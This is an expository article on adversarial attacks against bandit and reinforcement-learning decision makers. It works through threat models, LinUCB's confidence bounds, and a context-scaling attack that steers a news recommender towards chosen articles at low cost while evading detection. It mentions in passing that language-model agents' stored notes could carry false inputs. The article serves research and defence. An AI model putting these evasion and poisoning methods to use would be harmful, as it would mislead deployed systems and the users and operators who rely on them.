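# Attacks on the contexts, observations and history of sequential decision makers

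## How sequential decision makers use what they see

A sequential decision maker is a program that chooses actions one after another, using what it has observed so far. Examples include news recommenders, advertising systems, robot controllers, and language-model agents that read tool outputs and stored notes. Each relies only on a description of the present situation and a record of what happened before, so an attacker who falsifies either one can steer its decisions without altering any rewards. The theory of such attacks builds on the older fields of bandit algorithms and reinforcement learning.

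Suppose a news site picks one article to highlight for each visitor. A football fan arrives, but malware on her computer has rewritten her browsing history, so the site receives the profile of someone who reads about pensions. The site highlights a football story, and she clicks on it because she likes football. The site records the click under the false profile, as evidence that pension readers like football. If the site had shown her an article on annuities, she would have ignored it, and the site would have counted that as evidence against showing annuities to pension readers. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of tampering with a user's browsing history and stresses that the algorithm sees the false profile while the reward still depends on the true one.

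### Contextual bandits and regret

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) models the same task, without an attacker, for the front page of Yahoo!. In each round $t$, the algorithm receives a context $x_t$, a list of $d$ numbers that describes the visitor. It chooses one of the available articles, called arms, and receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. It receives no feedback on the articles it did not choose. This kind of repeated choice is called a contextual bandit.

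The Yahoo! profiles recorded gender, ten age bands, about 200 locations and about 1,000 yes-or-no categories of past behaviour on the company's sites. Li and colleagues compressed each profile to six numbers. Five measured how strongly the visitor belonged to each of five groups of users, and the sixth was a constant. Anyone who can move a visitor from one group to another can therefore change all the information about her that this version of the algorithm uses. The site also had a reason to keep using the profiles, because on recorded traffic the contextual method won 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored them.

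The usual model assumes that the expected reward is linear in the context. Each arm $a$ has an unknown coefficient vector $\theta_a$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid x_t, a] = x_t^\top \theta_a .$$

Regret measures how much reward the algorithm loses because it does not know these coefficients:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_t^\top\theta_{a_t^*}-x_t^\top\theta_{a_t}\right),\qquad a_t^*=\arg\max_a x_t^\top\theta_a .$$

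Here $a_t$ is the arm chosen and $x_t$ is the true context. If the site receives a false profile, it chooses an article based on that profile, but the regret is still measured against the best article for the real visitor.

An algorithm is "no-regret" when $R_T=o(T)$, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Despite the name, total regret may keep growing forever, as long as the average per round shrinks to zero. If regret is exactly $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the average is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators can't compute regret in a live system because they don't know the value of the optimal choices.

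### LinUCB

LinUCB, which Li and colleagues introduced for the Yahoo! task, fits the linear model and adds a bonus for uncertainty. For each arm it keeps a matrix $A_a$, which starts as the identity, and a vector $b_a$, which starts at zero. After a round in which it chose arm $a$, it updates both:

$$A_a \leftarrow A_a + x_t x_t^\top, \qquad b_a \leftarrow b_a + r_t x_t .$$

The estimated coefficients are $\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$. This is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero while data are scarce.

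LinUCB then works out how far the prediction for the present visitor might be off. The confidence width is $\alpha\sqrt{x_t^\top A_a^{-1}x_t}$, which is large when the arm's past contexts contain little that resembles $x_t$. Finally it takes the most optimistic view of every arm and picks the best:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\left(\hat\theta_a^\top x_t+\alpha\sqrt{x_t^\top A_a^{-1}x_t}\right).$$

The algorithm can choose an arm because its past rewards were high or because there is little data on it. In the second case, choosing the arm gives the algorithm some of the data it lacked.

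The football fan's visit shows how a false context changes these sums. Suppose that contexts have two entries, one for football and one for pensions, and that the football story is new. If the fan clicks and the algorithm receives the true context $(1,0)$, the estimate becomes $\hat\theta=(0.5,\,0)$, and the width for football fans falls from $\alpha$ to about $0.71\alpha$. If it receives the false context $(0,1)$ instead, the same click makes the estimate $(0,\,0.5)$, and the width falls for pension readers. The algorithm therefore credits the story to pension readers and becomes more certain about them, although none of them has seen it. If $n$ real pension readers then see the story and none of them clicks, the estimate for their group falls to $1/(n+2)$, so it takes eight such visits to bring it down to 0.1.

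LinUCB gets these corrections only when it shows the story to pension readers. If an error makes an arm look too good, the algorithm tends to choose that arm and collect the data that reveal the error. An error that makes an arm look too bad is harder to correct, because the algorithm stops choosing the arm and collects no more data on it. The same false record has also already shrunk the bonus that might have led the algorithm to try the arm again.

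How large should $\alpha$ be? Li and colleagues used $\alpha = 1+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$ for an error probability of $\delta$, or about 2.36 for 95% confidence. Their justification treats an arm's past rewards as independent once the contexts are given, which is awkward for an algorithm whose earlier rewards decide what it records next. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved a width that holds however the sequence of contexts arises, even if each depends on everything before it. In the form that Garcelon and colleagues use, it replaces $\alpha$ by

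$$\beta_{t,a}=\sigma\sqrt{d\log\frac{1+L^2(1+n_a)/\lambda}{\delta}}+S\sqrt{\lambda},$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, $n_a$ counts the past choices of arm $a$, $L$ and $S$ cap the lengths of the contexts and of the coefficient vectors, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty (1 in the formulas above). With widths of this kind, regret grows in proportion to $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

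The proof assumes that the average reward in each record equals $x^\top\theta$, where $x$ is the context in that record. The contexts may come in any order and from any source, but they must be the ones that produced the rewards. A false profile violates this assumption, and the confidence interval may then exclude the true coefficients no matter how much data the algorithm collects.

LinUCB can keep regret sublinear even when its confidence intervals miss the true value. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, studied a version with a single coefficient vector and a fixed set of action vectors. They proved that any fixed positive interval width keeps regret sublinear when the boundary of the action set curves smoothly everywhere, because the curvature forces the algorithm to keep exploring. On a polygon, a width that is too small produces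 regret proportional to $T$ with constant probability. A short list of articles has corners rather than a smoothly curved boundary, so a recommender should not count on the result for smooth sets. The theorem also assumes that every record is truthful, so it covers overconfident intervals but not false data.

Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead of optimism. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) analyses a version that keeps the same ridge statistics as LinUCB, draws a random coefficient vector from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, and plays the arm that is best for that draw. The distribution is wide where there is little data, so poorly known arms still get played. Regret is at most of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts after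 watching all earlier rounds. It does not protect against an attacker who falsifies the contexts, because the adversary it covers decides which visitor arrives, and the algorithm still sees that visitor's real profile.

### When actions change what comes next

In a contextual bandit, the choice of article doesn't affect who visits next, but each action a car or robot takes helps determine its next situation. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ and probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the present state and action. Gazi and colleagues treat the contextual bandit as the special case in which the process ends after one step.

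A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. To judge one, the theory adds up future rewards but shrinks each later one by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The sum $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$ is the discounted return, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the policy in effect looks about 100 steps ahead. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it recursively, as the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

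$$V^\pi(s)=r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s').$$

For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions takes the place of the policy's own choice:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\right].$$

Both are forms of the Bellman equation. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy. This policy needs no memory, because a program that observes the full state cannot choose better by also using its history.

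That condition often fails. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. A rule that reacts only to the latest view must behave the same way in all of them. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) handles such cases by adding an observation function $O(o\mid s',a)$, the probability of receiving signal $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. This gives two parallel sequences, which *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) calls the core process (the true states) and the observation process (the signals). The agent sees only the signals. The function $O$ may be noisy, but it is fixed, whereas an attacker may adapt the signals to mislead the agent.

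To act well in a POMDP, an agent needs its history, though not in full. It can keep a belief $b$, the probability of each state given everything observed and done so far. After action $a$ and signal $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s p(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)} .$$

If the model is right, no further detail of the past would help.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the right door earns 10 and opening the tiger's costs 100. The agent may also listen, at a cost of 1, and listening identifies the correct side with probability 0.85. Start with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left and suppose the agent hears it there. Listening does not move the tiger, so the new belief is

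$$\frac{0.85\times 0.5}{0.85\times 0.5+0.15\times 0.5}=0.85 .$$

Opening the right-hand door now would earn $0.85\times 10-0.15\times 100=-6.5$ on average, so the agent does better to listen again. A second report of "left" raises the belief to about 0.97 and the expected reward to about 6.7. From an even start, the best long-run policy is to listen until one side leads by two reports. If hearing accuracy is only 0.65, the required lead grows to five, so the policy depends on an assumption about how reliable the sensor is.

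### How long a false input lasts

Suppose the tiger is on the left and an attacker changes the first report to "right" but alters no later ones. The agent's belief in "left" drops to 0.15. A single sensor error can now send the agent to the tiger's door, whereas the agent opens the safe door only after "left" gains three reports on "right". Under the policy just described, the altered report raises the chance of opening the wrong door from about 3% to about 18%.

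*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes agents in a general form that covers both the tiger problem and the recommender. The agent holds an internal state $z_t$, acts on it, and updates it with each new observation: $z_{t+1}=SU(z_t,a_t,o_{t+1})$, where $SU$ is the state-update function. In the tiger problem, $z_t$ is the belief. In LinUCB, it is the sums $A_a$ and $b_a$, which Li and colleagues note can also be read as a belief, a normal distribution over the unknown coefficients. Both programs discard the raw inputs and keep a summary, so a false input becomes part of the summary used for every later choice.

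The two summaries differ in how long an altered input affects them. Opening a door places the tiger at random again and returns the belief to 0.5, so the altered report has no further influence. LinUCB's sums never reset. Its coefficients are also shared by all visitors, so one person's false profile changes what other people see. Gazi and colleagues describe health applications that pool data across users in a similar way, because each patient supplies too little data to learn from alone.

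LinUCB revises its policy while in use, but many reinforcement learning systems do not. Gazi and colleagues cite the agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then deployed it as a fixed controller. A false observation cannot change such a policy, but it can cause a bad action that leaves the car in a position from which it cannot recover, even with accurate observations. A policy with fixed weights can also have a memory, as a language-model agent with stored notes does. A false input can then keep influencing decisions after the observations become accurate again.

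Few deployed policies stay fixed, however. Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers analyse the data from one deployment and use them to build the next, so an observation falsified during one deployment may enter the training data for the next policy.

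## Stating what the attacker can see and change

The football fan's false profile could come from malware on her own computer, which falsifies only her profile. It could also come from someone who controls the site's connection to all its visitors, which exposes every profile and perhaps every click. A defence that works against the malware may be useless against the interceptor, so analysts need to write down what the attacker can see and change before they can find the worst attack or prove anything about a defence.

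Such statements tend to follow a common outline. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the attacker's objective, knowledge and capabilities. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur. For a sequential decision maker, it helps to split capabilities into which information the attacker can reach and how much they can change it. This gives five questions: where does the attacker enter, when, with what knowledge, for what purpose, and within what limits?

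### Four points of attack in one time step

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits each time step into four exchanges. The environment enters a state $s_t$, the victim receives an observation $o_t$, the environment receives an action $a_t$, and the victim receives a reward $r_t$. An attacker can alter any of the four.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a car that plans its route by GPS. In a state attack, the attacker moves the car, which changes the GPS reading, the reward and the next state. In an observation attack, the attacker falsifies the coordinates without moving the car. The policy then chooses an action that suits the false position, but the car carries it out from the true one and may hit a wall. In an action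 attack, the policy receives the true position and chooses a suitable action, but the attacker replaces the steering command before it reaches the wheels. In a reward attack, the attacker changes only the reward that the victim receives. This has no effect on how a fixed policy drives, but a policy that is still learning will make different choices later.

For an observation attack with false observation $\tilde o_t$, the step becomes

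$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde o_t),\qquad r_t\sim R(s_t,a_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The false observation directly affects only the agent's choice of action. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state $s_t$. Zhang and colleagues call an MDP with such an attacker a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP).

McMahan and colleagues compared three of the attacks on a 10 × 10 grid, where the victim has 20 steps to walk from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. Without an attack, the best policy earns 3. The attacker could act only in two unmonitored regions of the grid. False observations lowered the return to −100, equivalent to entering lava five times, and altered actions lowered it to −160. Moving the victim directly did the least damage, although it seems the most powerful of the three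 attacks. It kept the victim from the goal but lowered the return only to 0, because a victim that can still see its true position walks straight out of the lava.

Other authors classify attacks differently. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, groups false observations, changes to the environment and changes to training data as attacks on the state space, and places most published attacks in that group. Readers who see the term "state attack" therefore need to check what the attacker altered.

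### A true reward under a false description

False contexts and false rewards corrupt a learner's records in different ways. Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, define both for a linear contextual bandit. If the attacker adds $c$ to the reward, the algorithm records $(x,\,r+c)$. If the attacker replaces the context $x$ by $\tilde x$, the algorithm records $(\tilde x,\,r)$ with the true reward $r$, as in the football fan's case. Under the linear model, the average error in this second kind of record is

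$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,a]-\tilde x^\top\theta_a=(x-\tilde x)^\top\theta_a .$$

Suppose football fans click on a football story 60% of the time and pension readers 5%. If the site shows the story to a fan with a pension reader's profile, the recorded reward is on average 0.55 higher than it would be for a real pension reader. An attacker could get the same effect by forging clicks from real pension readers. But the error from a false profile depends on which article the site shows. If fans click on an annuity article 2% of the time and pension readers 40%, the same false profile makes the recorded reward for that article 0.38 too low on average.

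An attacker who falsifies rewards sets the error directly, whereas one who falsifies contexts has to know or guess the coefficients to control it. This helps explain why Garcelon and colleagues could build a reward attack that works on any no-regret algorithm when rewards are bounded, but needed further assumptions about the algorithm to attack contexts. However, a false context arrives before the choice, so it can spoil the current round as well as the record, while a false reward affects only later rounds.

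Researchers disagree about how hard it is to attack contexts. Garcelon and colleagues argue that changes to cookies are subtler than changes to clicks, and that malware on a user's device can't easily forge a purchase. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *Learning to Attack*, call context attacks the hardest kind because the attacker must act before the algorithm chooses. The difficulty depends on the entry point. Someone who intercepts traffic has to alter each context just before the algorithm chooses, but malware can rewrite a browsing history days before the visit.

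### Timing, knowledge and goals

An attacker can alter logged data before training, inputs during learning, or the observations a trained policy receives. Altered logs are especially dangerous in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such a learner can't correct its errors by trying actions out. NIST calls attacks on training data poisoning and attacks on the inputs of a deployed model evasion. An attack on LinUCB's inputs is both, because LinUCB learns while in use.

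An attack's name doesn't reliably indicate when the attack takes place. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) uses "profile pollution" for changes to a user's history after training, which alter that user's recommendations. *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) uses the term for changes to some users' histories in the training data, which alter the model.

The attacker's knowledge also has standard labels. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Analysts study white-box attackers mainly to test a system against the worst case, since a defence that relies on secrecy fails when the secret leaks.

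Attackers described as "black-box" can have very different powers. Telikani and Gandomi's attacker reads every true context and every chosen arm, but no rewards or parameters. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an attacker targeting a robot can submit images and instructions of their choice and read the resulting actions. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) prepares the attack using only recordings of the task and never queries the victim, but does read the victim's observations during the attack. A threat statement should therefore state what the attacker can read and whether they can test inputs on the victim.

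Some attacks need almost no knowledge. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), the attacker picks one random permutation of the states and applies it to every state the victim sees. The victim's records then pair false states with true actions and rewards. The attack does its damage when the victim applies its policy to the true states. A victim that learns from scratch and always acts on states permuted in the same way would lose little, because the attacker has only renamed them.

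McMahan and colleagues express the attacker's purpose as a reward function $g(s,a,r)$. An attacker who wants to minimize the victim's reward has $g=-r$. One who wants the victim to take particular actions has $g=1$ when the victim's action matches a target policy and 0 otherwise. The two goals can conflict. A seller who wants more exposure for a product does not need the site to perform badly, and the product may even suit some visitors. A test that checks only for a large fall in reward could miss this attacker.

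### Limits on what the attacker may change

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, gave these choices a common form, borrowed from control theory. The learner is the system under control, with a model $w_t$ that changes by a rule $f$, and the attacker's interventions $u_t$ are the control inputs:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\; g_T(w_T)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}g_t(w_t,u_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_{t+1}=f(w_t,u_t),\; u_t\in U_t .$$

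The final cost $g_T$ is high when the attack fails to do the intended harm. The running cost $g_t$ measures effort, either as the size of each change or as 1 for each step of the attack. The set $U_t$ contains the changes the attacker can make. Zhu's bandit example lets the attacker alter only rewards, to avoid the complication of false states. McMahan, Zhu and colleagues later included false observations by treating the attacker's problem as its own MDP.

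In an SA-MDP, when the true state is $s$, the attacker can show the victim only observations from a set $B(s)$. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem can become trivial without such a limit. An unrestricted attacker can show the same observation in every state, which tells the victim nothing about the true one. A common choice for $B(s)$ is every observation within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true state, though $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret without its units, since 0.1 could be in metres or radians. The set can also vary with the state. On McMahan and colleagues' grid, it contained every position in the unmonitored regions and only the true position elsewhere.

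A permitted set limits the change at each step but lets the attacker act at every step. A total budget $C$ limits the sum of the changes. Ding and colleagues require $\sum_t c_t\le C$, where $c_t$ adds up the lengths of the changes to all arms' feature vectors in round $t$. They also require the altered vectors to stay within the normal range, so that a simple range check can't expose the attack. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) instead limits the number of rounds with false rewards, and *ARB4WM* (2026) lets the attacker alter only every $n$th frame. Telikani and Gandomi combine a limit per step with a total budget. They define the budget as a limit on the total size of the changes, but their algorithm subtracts 1 for every attacked round, so it limits the number of attacked rounds.

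Two attacks on a run of 10,000 rounds show how much this matters. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) compares the sum $\sum_t c_t$ with $\sqrt{T\sum_t c_t^2}$, which gives large changes more weight. In that paper $c_t$ measures changes to rewards and transitions, but the arithmetic is the same for contexts.

| Attack | Rounds altered | Largest change | Sum | $\sqrt{T\sum_t c_t^2}$ |
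|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in every round | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in each of 100 rounds | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two attacks have equal sums, but a cap of 0.05 per round would rule out the attack on 100 rounds and allow the other, while a cap of 500 attacked rounds would do the opposite. The choice of measure also affects what a defender can prove. For linear contextual bandits, the regret bound of Wei and colleagues' efficient algorithm grows with the root-mean-square measure, so the part of the bound due to the attack is ten times larger for the attack on 100 rounds.

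Even attacks that are equal on all these measures can do different amounts of damage. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment with a bandit algorithm that also has to manage limited resources. In both cases, the attacker altered the same 1,200 of 40,000 rounds by 0.20 each, for a total of 240. Relative regret was 0.416% when the attacker changed the rewards and 0.907% when the attacker changed the recorded resource use.

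An attacker may care more about avoiding detection than about keeping each change small. Franzmeyer and colleagues limit the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between what the victim normally experiences and what it experiences under attack. If the divergence is zero, no test on the victim's data can detect the attack better than guessing. In their example, the environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the expected return from 1 to 0, but also swaps the frequencies of the two reports, which gives a divergence of about 0.23. If the attacker instead lies every time in state 1 and half the time in state 2, the victim still sees state 1 a third of the time. The divergence is then zero and the return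 is 1/6, although two thirds of the reports are false and each false report is as wrong as it can be.

A small change can also be easy to detect. The Yahoo! profiles contained an entry that was always 1. Changing it to 1.001 in every round adds only 10 to the sum over 10,000 rounds, but the divergence is infinite and the attack is obvious to anyone who looks at the data. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weaker definition of "stealthy", which requires only that the loss of reward stay below a threshold that the operator monitors while the attacker tries to make the agents violate their safety limits.

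### The checklist for a recommender and a robot

The five questions might have these answers for a news site with one infected visitor and for a robot arm that acts on camera images.

| Question | Recommender | Robot with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the attacker enter? | One visitor's profile; her clicks stay true | Part of the image; joint readings and instructions stay true |
| When? | While the algorithm learns | After training |
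| With what knowledge? | Full knowledge of the algorithm, as a worst case | Full knowledge of the policy, as a worst case |
| For what purpose? | More exposure for one seller's articles | A wrong movement near a chosen object |
| Within what limits? | Valid profiles, only on her visits | Any pixels inside one small region, in every frame |

The recommender's entry point is realistic. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* cites earlier work that added fake views to users' logs on YouTube, Amazon and Google Search through cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes the visitor's own browser send requests to another site. The limits in the table also give an upper bound on $C$. If the infected visitor makes one in every thousand visits, the attacker can alter 1,000 of a million rounds. Two contexts of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so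 $C$ is at most 2,000. If each of 20 articles has its own feature vector and the attacker can alter all of them, the bound rises to 40,000 under Ding and colleagues' definition.

An attacker might print a patch and leave it on the robot's table. The attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* can place one patch in view but can't tamper with the model, the training data, the robot's state or its instructions. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the attacker can change the goal after printing the patch, because moving it selects a different object. A test with the patch in one position would therefore miss part of the threat.

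*CertVLA* (2026) defines a permitted set for this case in which the attacker may put any content into one region of at most $P\times P$ pixels and may change it at every step. This covers both a printed patch, whose content stays fixed, and a screen that shows a new picture in each frame. However, the set limits the patch's size in the image, which depends on its distance from the camera. A patch 32 pixels wide at 50 cm covers 2% of a 224 × 224 pixel image. When a camera on the robot's wrist is 10 cm away, the same patch is 160 pixels wide and covers about half of the image.

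## Altering contexts while a bandit algorithm learns

Suppose an attacker can change every profile before a news site receives it, but the clicks that come back are genuine. To promote one article, the attacker must make the others look worse than they are, using only false profiles. Garcelon and colleagues found that an attacker can do this to LinUCB simply by multiplying the whole profile by a constant.

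### Scaling the context

The attacker picks a set of target arms $A^\dagger$ to promote. In each round, they read the true context $x_t$ and compute which arm LinUCB would choose. If it is a target arm, they do nothing. Otherwise they replace $x_t$ with $\kappa x_t$, where $\kappa > 1$.

LinUCB still chooses the same non-target arm in that round, because both parts of its score grow in proportion to the length of the context:

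$$\hat\theta_a^\top(\kappa x)+\beta_a\sqrt{(\kappa x)^\top A_a^{-1}(\kappa x)}=\kappa\left(\hat\theta_a^\top x+\beta_a\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}\right).$$

Scaling the context increases every arm's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The attacker relies on this because the false record must go to a non-target arm. If scaling could switch the choice to a target arm, the false record would damage the arm the attacker wants to promote.

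The harm comes when LinUCB updates its estimates, because it stores an ordinary reward next to an oversized context. If all of an arm's records carry the factor $\kappa$, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ gives

$$\tilde\theta_a=\Big(\lambda I+\kappa^2\sum xx^\top\Big)^{-1}\kappa\sum r\,x=\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\kappa^2}I+\sum xx^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum r\,x,$$

where the sums run over the rounds in which LinUCB chose the arm. Everything after $1/\kappa$ is the estimate that the true contexts would have given under a weaker penalty. It tends to $\theta_a$, so the attacked estimate tends to $\theta_a/\kappa$. The confidence width shrinks by the same factor.

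In a simple example, each context is a single number. Every visitor has a true context of 1, a popular article earns 0.8 on average, and the target article earns 0.5. The attacker uses $\kappa=4$. Whenever LinUCB chooses the popular article, it records a reward of about 0.8 at a context of 4, so its estimate for that article tends to $0.8/4=0.2$. The attacker leaves the target's records alone, so the estimate for the target tends to 0.5. LinUCB therefore settles on the target, which is the worse article.

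The attacker can achieve this with very few changes. Suppose that rewards always equal their averages, the ridge penalty is 1, and the width multiplier is 2.36, the 95% setting that Li and colleagues used. Both articles start with the same score, and LinUCB tries the popular one first.

| Attack | Round | Popular article's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.53 |
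| 4 | about 5,070 | 0.49 |

Between attacks, LinUCB chooses the target, whose score falls towards 0.5 as its confidence width narrows. LinUCB returns to the popular article only when the target's score drops below the popular article's, and each return lets the attacker push the popular article's score down further. After the fourth attack, the popular article's score is below 0.5, and LinUCB never chooses it again. Over 10,000 rounds, the attacker changes four contexts by 3 each, a total change of 12, and the site loses about 3,000 in reward.

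One NeurIPS reviewer of Garcelon and colleagues' paper asked how this differs from altering rewards, since rewards are linear in the context. One difference is visible in the example, where a reward of 0.8 at a context of 4 adds 16 to the popular article's $A_a$ and 3.2 to its $b_a$. Sixteen visits with a context of 1 and a reward of 0.2 would add the same amounts. A single scaled context makes the article look worse and also reduces LinUCB's uncertainty about it as much as those sixteen visits would. Changing one reward can't reduce that uncertainty.

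### What the proof requires

Garcelon and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds under several assumptions. Expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every context, at least one target arm has an expected reward of at least $\nu>0$, and the attacker knows $\nu$. The attacker can intervene in any round and knows LinUCB's current parameters, so it can compute LinUCB's choice in advance. LinUCB assumes that no context is longer than $L$, so the true contexts must be no longer than $\nu L/2$ to stay within that limit when the attacker scales them by $\kappa=2/\nu$.

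Let $N$ be the number of rounds, out of $T$, in which LinUCB chooses a non-target arm. With $K$ arms, the proposition states that with probability at least $1-K\delta$,

$$N\le 32K^2G^3,\qquad \sum_{t}\|x_t-\tilde x_t\|\le\frac{64K^2}{\nu}G^3,\qquad G=\frac{\lambda}{\kappa^2}+\sigma^2d\log\frac{\lambda d+TL^2\kappa^2}{d\lambda\delta}.$$

The proof compares the scores LinUCB gives to the arms. As long as the confidence intervals hold, some target arm scores at least $\nu$. A non-target arm has an expected reward of at most 1, so after the attack it scores at most $(1+2w)/\kappa=\nu(1+2w)/2$, where $w$ is roughly the confidence width it would have had with true contexts. LinUCB can choose this arm only if its score is at least $\nu$, which requires $w\ge 1/2$. Each time LinUCB chooses the arm, the new data narrows its confidence width for similar contexts, so $w$ can be that large in only a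 small number of rounds.

The abstract of Garcelon and colleagues gives the attack cost as $O(\log T)$, and Ding and colleagues repeat this figure. But $G$ grows like $\log T$, so the proposition bounds the cost by the cube of a logarithm. Solving the last inequality in the proof for $N$ gives a squared logarithm instead. All three bounds grow far more slowly than $T$, so the average cost per round tends to zero whichever is right.

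For runs of realistic length, the constants matter more. The synthetic experiment described below had 10 arms, 30 numbers per context and a noise variance of 0.01. With $\nu=0.5$, the proposition's upper bound is about 700,000 non-target choices over the experiment's million rounds, but LinUCB made about 14,500. The proposition shows that the attack eventually succeeds, but it is little help in predicting how soon.

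The limit on context length is the hardest assumption to meet. If some true contexts are longer than $\nu L/2$, the attacker has to reduce the factor to $\min(2/\nu,\,L/\|x\|)$ to stay within $L$, and the proof no longer applies. Another reviewer pointed out that even when the assumption holds, the altered contexts are longer than any true one. With $\nu=0.1$, true contexts have length at most $L/20$ and altered ones can reach $L$, so the altered contexts would pass a check against $L$ but be detected by a comparison with the usual lengths.

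Some ways of preparing data expose or undo scaling. The Yahoo! profiles contain a constant 1, which scaling by 4 would visibly change to 4. Rescaling every incoming profile to length 1 removes the attacker's factor. Neither measure helps against an attacker who changes the mix of interests in a profile instead of its length.

### Results on three datasets

Garcelon and colleagues ran the scaling attack for a million rounds on synthetic data with 10 arms, on ratings of 40 jokes from the Jester collection, and on MovieLens ratings of 3,794 films. They chose 30% of the arms at random as targets, gave the attacker the exact value of $\nu$, and capped the length of the altered contexts at $L$. The table shows how often each algorithm chose a target arm, first without the attack and then with it.

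| Algorithm | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.9% → 98.6% | 26.6% → 98.4% | 31.1% → 99.6% |
| ε-greedy | 25.7% → 89.7% | 25.9% → 99.9% | 31.8% → 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 27.2% → 30.9% | 26.1% → 97.3% | 33.2% → 98.8% |

The proof covers only LinUCB, whose choices the attacker can predict exactly. The ε-greedy algorithm picks the arm with the highest estimate most of the time and a random arm otherwise. In these experiments the chance of a random pick in round $t$ was $1/\sqrt t$, or about 2,000 random picks in a million rounds. Its choices were therefore almost as predictable as LinUCB's, which probably explains why the attack worked on ε-greedy.

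Thompson sampling makes a fresh random draw in every round, so the attacker often guesses wrong. If they expect a non-target arm and scale the context, but the draw favours a target arm, the false record goes to the target. A few such mistakes can lower the target's estimate a lot, because a scaled record carries so much weight. In the two-article example, if one in ten of the target's records had its context scaled by 4, the target's estimate would fall from 0.5 to 0.26, close to the popular article's 0.2. Garcelon and colleagues suspect that this happened on the synthetic data. They don't explain why the attack succeeded against Thompson sampling on the two real datasets.

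On the synthetic data, the attacker failed to promote the target arms under Thompson sampling, and the cost of the attack grew in proportion to $T$. But the algorithm's regret also grew in proportion to $T$, so it was not safe even on this data. An operator who checked only for unusual exposure of certain arms would have missed the loss.

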